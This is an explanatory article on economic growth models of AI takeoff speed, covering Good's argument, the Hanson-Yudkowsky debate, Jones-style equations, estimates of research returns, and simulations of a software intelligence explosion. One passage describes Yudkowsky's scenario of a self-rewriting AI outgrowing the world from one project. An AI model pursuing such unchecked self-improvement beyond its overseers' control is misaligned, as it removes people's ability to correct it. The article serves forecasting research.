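# Economic models of AI takeoff speed and expert forecasts of AI progress

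## What takeoff speed means, and the economics needed to model it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level performance to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Estimates of the period's length range from months to decades, and a shorter takeoff would give governments, companies and workers less time to react. Economists and AI researchers have studied takeoff speed with growth models in which AI does some or all of the work of improving AI. Others have surveyed researchers, economists and forecasters about when such systems will arrive and what will follow.

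### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated 1965 by later writers) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

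Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, and the next manages 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on its maker, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good needed the further premise that improvement does not get harder faster than the improver gets better. The philosopher David Chalmers named one version of this premise the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this thesis as the key issue. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the objection in economists' terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow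 if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the feedback loop.

Yudkowsky illustrated the premise with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons are released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Speed therefore depends on both the return from each round and how long a round takes. For AI, a round that only requires rewriting software could be far shorter than one that requires a new chip factory.

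Yudkowsky then described three views of the equivalent of k for AI. If it is below 1, machines need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, and self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI adds to growth as human science and investment already do, and the economy speeds up gradually. He thought it could be well above 1, because evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans, though he called his own short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

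### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had by then spent years arguing the point with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They traded blog posts in 2008 and debated in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff).

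Yudkowsky expected a local intelligence explosion, in which one project finds a few deep insights and builds an AI that can rewrite its own code. That AI would then outgrow the rest of the world from what he called a box in a basement. He argued that natural selection built brains and brains built science, but genes have rarely improved natural selection and no scientist has redesigned the brain. A self-rewriting AI could redesign the system that makes the improvements, so he thought past growth rates would be a poor guide to it.

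Hanson drew on three great accelerations in history, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He noted that the pioneers of farming and industry gained only a modest lead, because others copied them and traded with them. As a test case, he used the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, more than a small team can supply.

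Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether one project would pull away from everybody else, rather than over whether growth would be fast or slow. Hanson's own model of an economy run by software copies of human brains has world output doubling within months. He gave a small probability to one project pulling away, but thought somebody should work on that possibility. Neither man had much relevant data. Hanson's cases all involve inventors who could not upgrade themselves, which Yudkowsky said would change. Yudkowsky's theory was, as Hanson complained, new and untested. By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking for explicit curves of return on investment that historical evidence could contradict.

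The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took up the case for a gradual takeoff, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast one at about a third. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people now find an overnight takeoff plausible, since experiments and training runs take time.

### Production functions, elasticities and growth curves

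Economists start from a production function, a rule that gives the output from a set of inputs. For example, a bakery's hourly output in batches might be the square root of the product of its bakers and ovens, so four bakers and nine ovens make 6 batches. Doubling both inputs doubles output to 12, a property called constant returns to scale. Doubling only the bakers raises output to about 8.5, because they queue for the ovens.

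An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. In the bakery, 1% more bakers give about 0.5% more bread, so the elasticity of output to bakers is about 0.5.

In takeoff models the product is better AI software, meaning algorithms that get more capability out of a given amount of computing power. The inputs, together called research effort, are human researchers, AI labour and computing power for experiments. Diminishing returns like those from queuing for ovens apply here too, but the models also need a second kind, which arises because ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. The parameter β measures the strength of this effect. When the level of AI software doubles, the percentage growth that the same research effort can produce falls to a half if β is 1 and to a quarter if β is 2. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that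 industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growth steady.

Growth slows or speeds up depending on how the size of each improvement changes with the level already reached. In the table below, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after a year.

| Growth | Rule | After 1.5 years | After 1.75 years | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
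| Linear | Adds 1 each year | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 11 |
| Exponential | Doubles each year | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | 4 | 8 | Infinite | No value |

In the linear case, the yearly improvement does not depend on the level, so the elasticity is 0. In the exponential case it rises in proportion to the level, an elasticity of 1, and in this hyperbolic case the elasticity is 2. Cunningham and colleagues put the dividing line at 1, since the growth rate falls as the technology improves when the elasticity is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. (The threshold of 1 for Yudkowsky's k means something different, since a k above 1 gives only exponential growth.) The acceleration above the dividing line can be gradual. At a constant elasticity of 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity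 only after about fifteen times the length of the first doubling.

### Four events that share a name

Writers use "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" loosely, often for events that could happen separately.

Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable once AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. This definition describes what AI is able to do, so companies might still employ human researchers after AI meets it, because of regulation or slow adoption.

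Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Full automation may not produce it, although Good thought it would, because progress in a fully automated laboratory still slows down if β is high enough. Full automation is not strictly necessary either, since AI that does part of the research also strengthens the feedback loop. Acceleration driven by better AI software, with computing power held fixed, is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

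The infinity in the table's bottom row is a mathematical singularity. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case. No real technology reaches infinity, and elasticities can drop as bottlenecks appear, which would make an acceleration temporary. The date at which an equation reaches infinity is best read as a date by which the equation no longer holds, and the more interesting question is how far AI gets before then.

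Explosive economic growth concerns output and does not require superhuman intelligence. Today's economy can reinvest its output in more machines but cannot manufacture more workers, so it resembles the bakery with extra ovens and the same staff. Robots that could replace workers would remove that limit. 80,000 Hours describes modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 raise growth to 30% a year. Conversely, AI capabilities could advance quickly while the economy carries on much as before. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires, and the advance could be confined to the narrow kind.

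### Ways of measuring a takeoff

That last possibility is why researchers distinguish the speed of capabilities, or what AI systems can do, from the speed of impact, or what changes in the world as people use them. Law, politics, caution and the time businesses take to reorganise mainly affect the speed of impact. Some common measures of takeoff track capabilities, while others track impact.

Christiano's 2018 test is based on impact: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative, since a four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, while at 3% output takes about 23 years to double. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days, so much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate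 in Bostrom's terms.

Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, applied the test to history by looking for times when world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found two candidates, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be nearly unprecedented, although estimates of output in 4000 BC are of limited reliability.

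The test can also mislead, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year while the rest of output stays constant. Total output rises by 63% over three years and then more than doubles in the fourth. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

In 2023, Tom Davidson, now at the research institute Forethought, proposed measuring takeoff speed by capability, as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Delays in adoption do not affect this measure, but no statistical office records what AI could do, whereas output figures exist.

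Another approach measures takeoff speed by how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in a single year. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI systems that a fixed stock of chips can run has recently more than tripled each year because of better algorithms. Three years of such progress in one would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, and each would also be more capable. The unit is intuitive but hard to interpret, because the recent pace depended a good deal on rapid growth in computing power.

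### Where measured progress stands in late 2026

One of the two main measures of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. The AI company Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined during an 11-week investigation of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the compressed-years unit, that is about two years of progress in one year, for one company on its own index.

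An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks that METR predicts it will complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted far better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Horizons were therefore growing very fast, but the growth rate itself was not yet rising, as it would in a self-sustaining acceleration.

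These time horizons have serious limits. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are for people new to the project. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmarks generally overstate AI's abilities, citing real research tasks inside OpenAI, where the task length that AI could complete 80%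 of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Progress is clearest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires a researcher's judgement, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

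## When AI that improves AI software speeds itself up

Good's argument lacked a premise about how quickly improvement gets harder. An equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 can supply one, although Jones was writing about human researchers:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures the gain from having more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but if λ is 0.5, progress rises only about 1.4 times, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. As before, the β in the exponent on A measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas.

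Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same and β is 0.8, each doubling of A takes about 74% longer than the one before. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially anyway because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what changes when AI does the research. Suppose a stock of chips with computing power C runs AI systems that can each do a researcher's job. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many of them. AI labour is therefore computing power times software efficiency, or L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

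dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, δ C^λ is constant and only A changes. Growth therefore accelerates if the exponent 1+λ−β is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Better software speeds up research by adding AI labour (λ) and slows it down by using up the easier ideas (β). According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff used the same approach in 1985 and Hans Moravec around the turn of the century, both to model AI that speeds up progress in computer chips.

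Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reach the same threshold with simple arithmetic. In their toy model, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months the same chips can therefore run two systems. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two systems finish them in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If it needs six papers, they take three months, and every later doubling takes 50% longer than the last. The break-even case is four papers, because the work then doubles along with the number of systems and every doubling takes two months.

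### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes four months. The table gives the length of the first five doublings, in months, for three values of β.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 15.4 |
| β = 1 (r = 1) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
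| β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 29.1 |

When β is 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 13% less time than the last. When β is 1.25, each takes about 19% more. Five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, take about 15 months with β at 0.8 and 29 months with β at 1.25.

The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, software is about 12 times as efficient if β is 0.8 and 6 times as efficient if β is 1.25. After two years, it is about 1,800 times as efficient in the first case and 21 times in the second, if β stays the same and the software does not approach a limit.

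Although r determines whether progress accelerates, the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes only about 5% less time than the last. Poor coordination among AI researchers would therefore make either an acceleration or a slowdown gentler.

The initial pace depends on how much research effort AI adds when it takes over the work. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to reach millions by the time AI could do all AI research. They guessed that the extra labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. But the first such systems could be slow. If they needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million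 copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

A large enough initial jump makes progress fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They roughly estimate that this is comparable to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in 2025 from better software and more hardware combined.

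### Estimates from chess engines and other software

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research, because the same equation applies to human effort. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the gains from extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if a field's efficiency grows by 30% a year and its research effort by 20%, its r is 1.5.

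This shortcut can be badly wrong, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found for the chess engine Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 Elo rating points as a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of about 2.4. When they fitted Jones's equation to the whole series, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps such as Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020, they got λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and an r of only 0.83.

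The two answers differ because Stockfish's growth had not reached a steady rate. On the fitted values, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency in the long run, so much of the 55% would be early gains that the project could not keep up. The standard error on r is 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value of 1 or slightly more. Erdil and colleagues also warn that causation may run both ways, since a project may run more tests when its prospects look good.

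They had much less data for four other kinds of software. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject, and efficiency by a single average rate of improvement over the whole period. In the table, SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. For reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, the figure concerns how much data the software needs rather than how much computing power.

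| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and its data are the weakest. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. With one observation per field, they also could not test whether Jones's equation fits these fields. Their prior for r was very wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. One observation narrowed it a good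 deal, but the intervals are valid only if the equation is right and the number of paper authors is a fair measure of effort.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014, when productivity grew by 1.4% a year and research effort by 5.2%. Their estimate is about 0.25, far below those for software. But the two series rose so closely together that the 66 yearly observations carried about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject, at conventional levels of significance, the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity. Such data can give a usable r if one assumes that research matters, but they provide little information about the gap between λ and β, which sets the pace of any acceleration.

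Later modellers have still had to choose a value. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the economy, takes 1.25 as the typical software result from Erdil and colleagues. It combines this with a λ of 0.4, which gives the acceleration of about 5% per doubling described above. It also allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate for AI research

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, which matches λ/β when λ is 1. They give most weight to the computer vision result because modern AI relies on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, whereas the solvers, the linear programming software and the chess algorithms mostly do not. They add that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI, where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked, found that r for large language models was at least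 as high as for computer vision.

Eth and Davidson also make a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by around 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. They call the assumptions behind this figure questionable, and the calculation uses the same shortcut that overstated r threefold for Stockfish.

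Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r to account for progress that training-efficiency data leave out. Developers improve a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it for particular tasks and by building "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Anthropic had informally estimated that such enhancements were worth a threefold increase in computing power each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms. Counting both would roughly double r. Entirely new abilities, which do not appear in efficiency figures, might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, "though with high uncertainty".

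This conclusion depends heavily on the adjustments, because the interval for computer vision alone includes values below 1. The adjustments are also more judgement than measurement. Doubling r for post-training work is correct only if research effort on it grew no faster than the number of deep learning researchers. It may well have grown faster, because post-training of language models was a small field until a few years ago.

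### Experiments also need computing power

Estimates based on growth rates attribute all measured progress to whichever input the economist counts. Erdil and colleagues counted researchers, but AI researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year. If some of the progress came from those experiments, research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and dividing by the growth rate of researchers alone makes r too high.

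Some recent figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues give an idea of the size of the error. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, research staff double and computing power grows 3.3-fold, the continuously compounded growth rates are 110%, 69% and 119%. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.6. If staff account for a third of research spending and computing power for the rest, total effort grows by about 103% and r falls to 1.1. The Stockfish estimate also suggests that leaving out computing power can inflate r. It measured effort by the number of tests, which is closer to experimental computing power than to headcount, and it is the only one of the five software estimates below 1.

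Measurement is only half of the problem. In a software intelligence explosion the chips are fixed by definition, so AI labour multiplies while computing power for experiments does not. Eth and Davidson accept that this could lower r significantly, and they offer several replies:

- Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on a laptop, then anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.
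- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.
- Abundant AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative tests and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.
- Research could move towards methods that need little computing power, such as scaffolding and better prompts.

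With hardware held fixed, they estimate that r is about 0.5 to 2, half the earlier range. These figures make a software intelligence explosion possible but far from certain.

The reply that experiments will need less compute is the most important, because the equation can represent it directly. If useful experiments stay the same size, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow with A, and the threshold stays at r = 1. But Eth and Davidson concede that useful experiments may have to grow along with the leading systems, since researchers might learn little about a much more capable model from tests on a small, old one. In that case, doubling A adds fewer experiments or none, and the outcome depends heavily on how well AI labour can substitute for experiments.

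Evidence on the pace of algorithmic progress gives some support to this worry. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale but 2.5 at the scale of leading models. If some improvements help only in large training runs, laboratories that can run only small experiments may miss them.

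### Later estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress

Eth and Davidson worked with a doubling time of about six months for AI software efficiency, or a fourfold gain each year. Other estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite three:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a threefold gain each year in pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text, which is a doubling every seven or eight months.
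- Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold for the whole process of building a model.
- Ho (2026) puts the gain for the whole process at tenfold, a doubling in less than four months.

The training needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates vary partly because they use different definitions, as pretraining is only one stage of building a model. Developers have also published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024, so recent estimates rely partly on guesses.

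Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure in their own estimate of r. Unlike the earlier authors, they count computing power for experiments as well as staff, weighting each by its share of spending. Both inputs have roughly tripled each year, so research effort has too, and their estimate of r is about 1, which is the threshold.

This is a better measure of effort than a headcount, but the resulting r depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. If research effort triples each year, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would imply an r of 2.1, and a 2.5-fold gain an r of about 0.8. The method also assumes steady growth, as it did for Stockfish. An r of 1 is the threshold only if better software raises all research effort in proportion, as L = CA implies when AI labour is the only input. This leaves open how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work.

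### Gains in efficiency and gains in intelligence

In this model, software that is 32 times as efficient gives a laboratory 32 times as many AI researchers, each no more capable than before. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, and says that a model of growing intelligence is still missing. Researchers can measure efficiency by the computing power needed for a given result, but they have no agreed scale for intelligence.

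Eth and Davidson try to make the equation cover gains in AI's intelligence as well as its efficiency by measuring both in the same unit. They count an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. However, it is unknown how many extra copies a given gain in intelligence is worth, and they admit that the unit is unclear until AI can do the research itself. Their estimates of r still rely mostly on efficiency data.

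The computer vision estimate measures the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can support depends on the computing power needed to run them. Eth and Davidson reply that training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates. In OpenAI's analysis of image recognition, the computing power needed to run a system halved every 15 months, and the computing power needed to train one halved every 16. Eth and Davidson also point out that developers can use gains in training efficiency to build a larger and more capable model instead of saving money.

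Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence and presumably would whenever that helped more. This reasoning holds as long as extra copies of the same system remain useful. If progress came to depend on ideas that no number of copies would find, λ would fall towards zero, and only more intelligent systems could keep research moving.

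## How long the acceleration could last

Once AI software crosses the threshold for acceleration, the acceleration could fade after a few doublings or continue until software is billions of times as efficient. The speed of improvement is also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the odds with a simulation. A year later, Ord examined what limits the speed of the feedback loop.

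### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The simulation begins when a company hands all of its AI research to AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the person and 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Computing power stays fixed from then on.

Labour enters research effort with an exponent of α. Since only labour grows, progress accelerates when αλ is greater than β, or equivalently when αr is above 1. With α at 0.5, their central value, r must exceed 2, compared with 1 if labour were the only input. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−αλ) times as long as the last. With their central values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, each doubling at first takes about 3% less time than the one before.

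If αr stayed above 1, software would become infinitely efficient at a finite date. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume a limit on software efficiency and lower αr by the same amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. Acceleration then lasts for a sixth of the doublings if αr starts at 1.2, and for 72% of them if it starts at 3.6. They concede that the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong, because returns might collapse far from the limit or hold up until software is close to it.

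The simulation has three main inputs. A fourth, αλ, affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research with computing power fixed (αr) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from extra parallel labour (αλ) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

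### How they chose the ranges

Davidson and Houlden compared several guesses for the initial speed-up. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. That implies a tenfold speed-up in software if software accounts for half of all progress. The researchers' separate estimates for each source of the gain, such as fewer bugs, implied a 28-fold speed-up. Interviews for the scenario AI 2027 implied 21-fold, and the simulation's own production function gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure, 8, as their middle value because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

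For αr they started from the computer vision estimate of Erdil and colleagues and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of αr |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, for which new algorithms are easier to find | 1.7 |
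| Software gets harder to improve before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The adjustments affect the final estimate more than the starting point does. The first one doubles the estimate, because small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Without it, the final figure would be 0.6, and progress would slow down from the first doubling. Davidson and Houlden also estimate αr from efficiency gains alone, at 1 to 2, and conclude that acceleration still looks fairly likely. But that estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6 if they also apply there.

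The distance to the limits involves the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 arithmetic operations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Software could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain, and they widen this to between 100 and a million times. They also list seven ways to learn more efficiently than the brain does. For example, people see little data for the size of their brains, most of it has nothing to do with their work, and they can share what they learn only through language. Multiplying their guesses for all seven gives a further factor of 10^4 to 10^14, but they cut the top figure to 10^10 because it seemed extreme and might count some gains twice.

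In total, efficiency could rise by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as a year of progress. For comparison, Epoch AI found no past gain in training efficiency much larger than a hundredfold.

Some researchers expect lower ceilings. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Ord notes that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm, and that the available training data lack much of the information some fields require. An explosion could therefore stall well below any fundamental limit on intelligence.

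### The results and what drives them

Davidson and Houlden used a Monte Carlo procedure to turn these ranges into probabilities. They ran the simulation many times, drawing a random value for each input on each run, and counted how often each outcome occurred. For every input except the distance to the limits, intervals whose ends had the same ratio were equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 had the same chance as one between 16 and 32. They measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, from hardware and software combined. Three years of progress is roughly the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

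| Progress from better software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The one-year figures are close to what the initial speed-up would give by itself, because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. Software accounts for half of recent progress, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent pace. The chosen range gives a 60% chance of an initial speed-up above 6. Making ten years of progress in one year requires a factor of 20, and the chance of an initial speed-up above that is 17%. The feedback loop matters more over four months, because ten years of progress in that time requires an average factor of 60, and no run starts that high.

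In a variant of the simulation where AI takes over research gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to more generous inputs. This variant starts earlier, when software is further from its limits and easier to improve. They also conclude that progress will not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. This conclusion follows directly from the main simulation's assumption that at most 16 years of progress are available in any run.

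Some readers objected that the calculation looks far more exact than its inputs. One asked why better learning algorithms should improve on the brain's by a factor of 3 to 30, rather than 300 or 3 million, when known physical limits hardly constrain the number. Davidson agreed that this guess was especially weak and that a wider range would make dramatic outcomes more likely. But he defended the method, saying that the model is only four lines of code and that writing it down lets critics try their own numbers. He and Houlden had also warned against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

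The objection is strongest against the ten-year result. When Davidson raised the upper limit a further millionfold, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, while the three-year result hardly changed. The three-year result depends mainly on the initial speed-up, and much of the evidence for that comes from guesses by a handful of researchers about a workforce nobody has yet observed.

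### Why infinity requires ever shorter rounds

The simulation has no minimum time for a doubling, so software could in principle double in an hour. Ord considers whether the feedback loop can run that fast. He uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps build.

Jones's equation has no generation time, so every gain feeds back into research at once. Suppose instead that software starts at level 2 and each round takes four months and adds the square of the current level. The level rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after 16 months. It is still finite at every date, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after two months.

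A curve can therefore have a vertical asymptote, a date at which it goes to infinity, only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. This requires the generation time to approach zero quickly. The table shows the total number of months each of four loops takes when the first round takes four months.

| Length of a round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 100 rounds | Infinitely many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
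| Always 4 months | 40 | 80 | 400 | Never |
| 10% shorter each time | 26 | 35 | Just under 40 | 40 |
| 10% shorter each time, but at least 1 month | 26 | 37 | 117 | Never |
| 4 months divided by the number of the round | 12 | 14 | 21 | Never |

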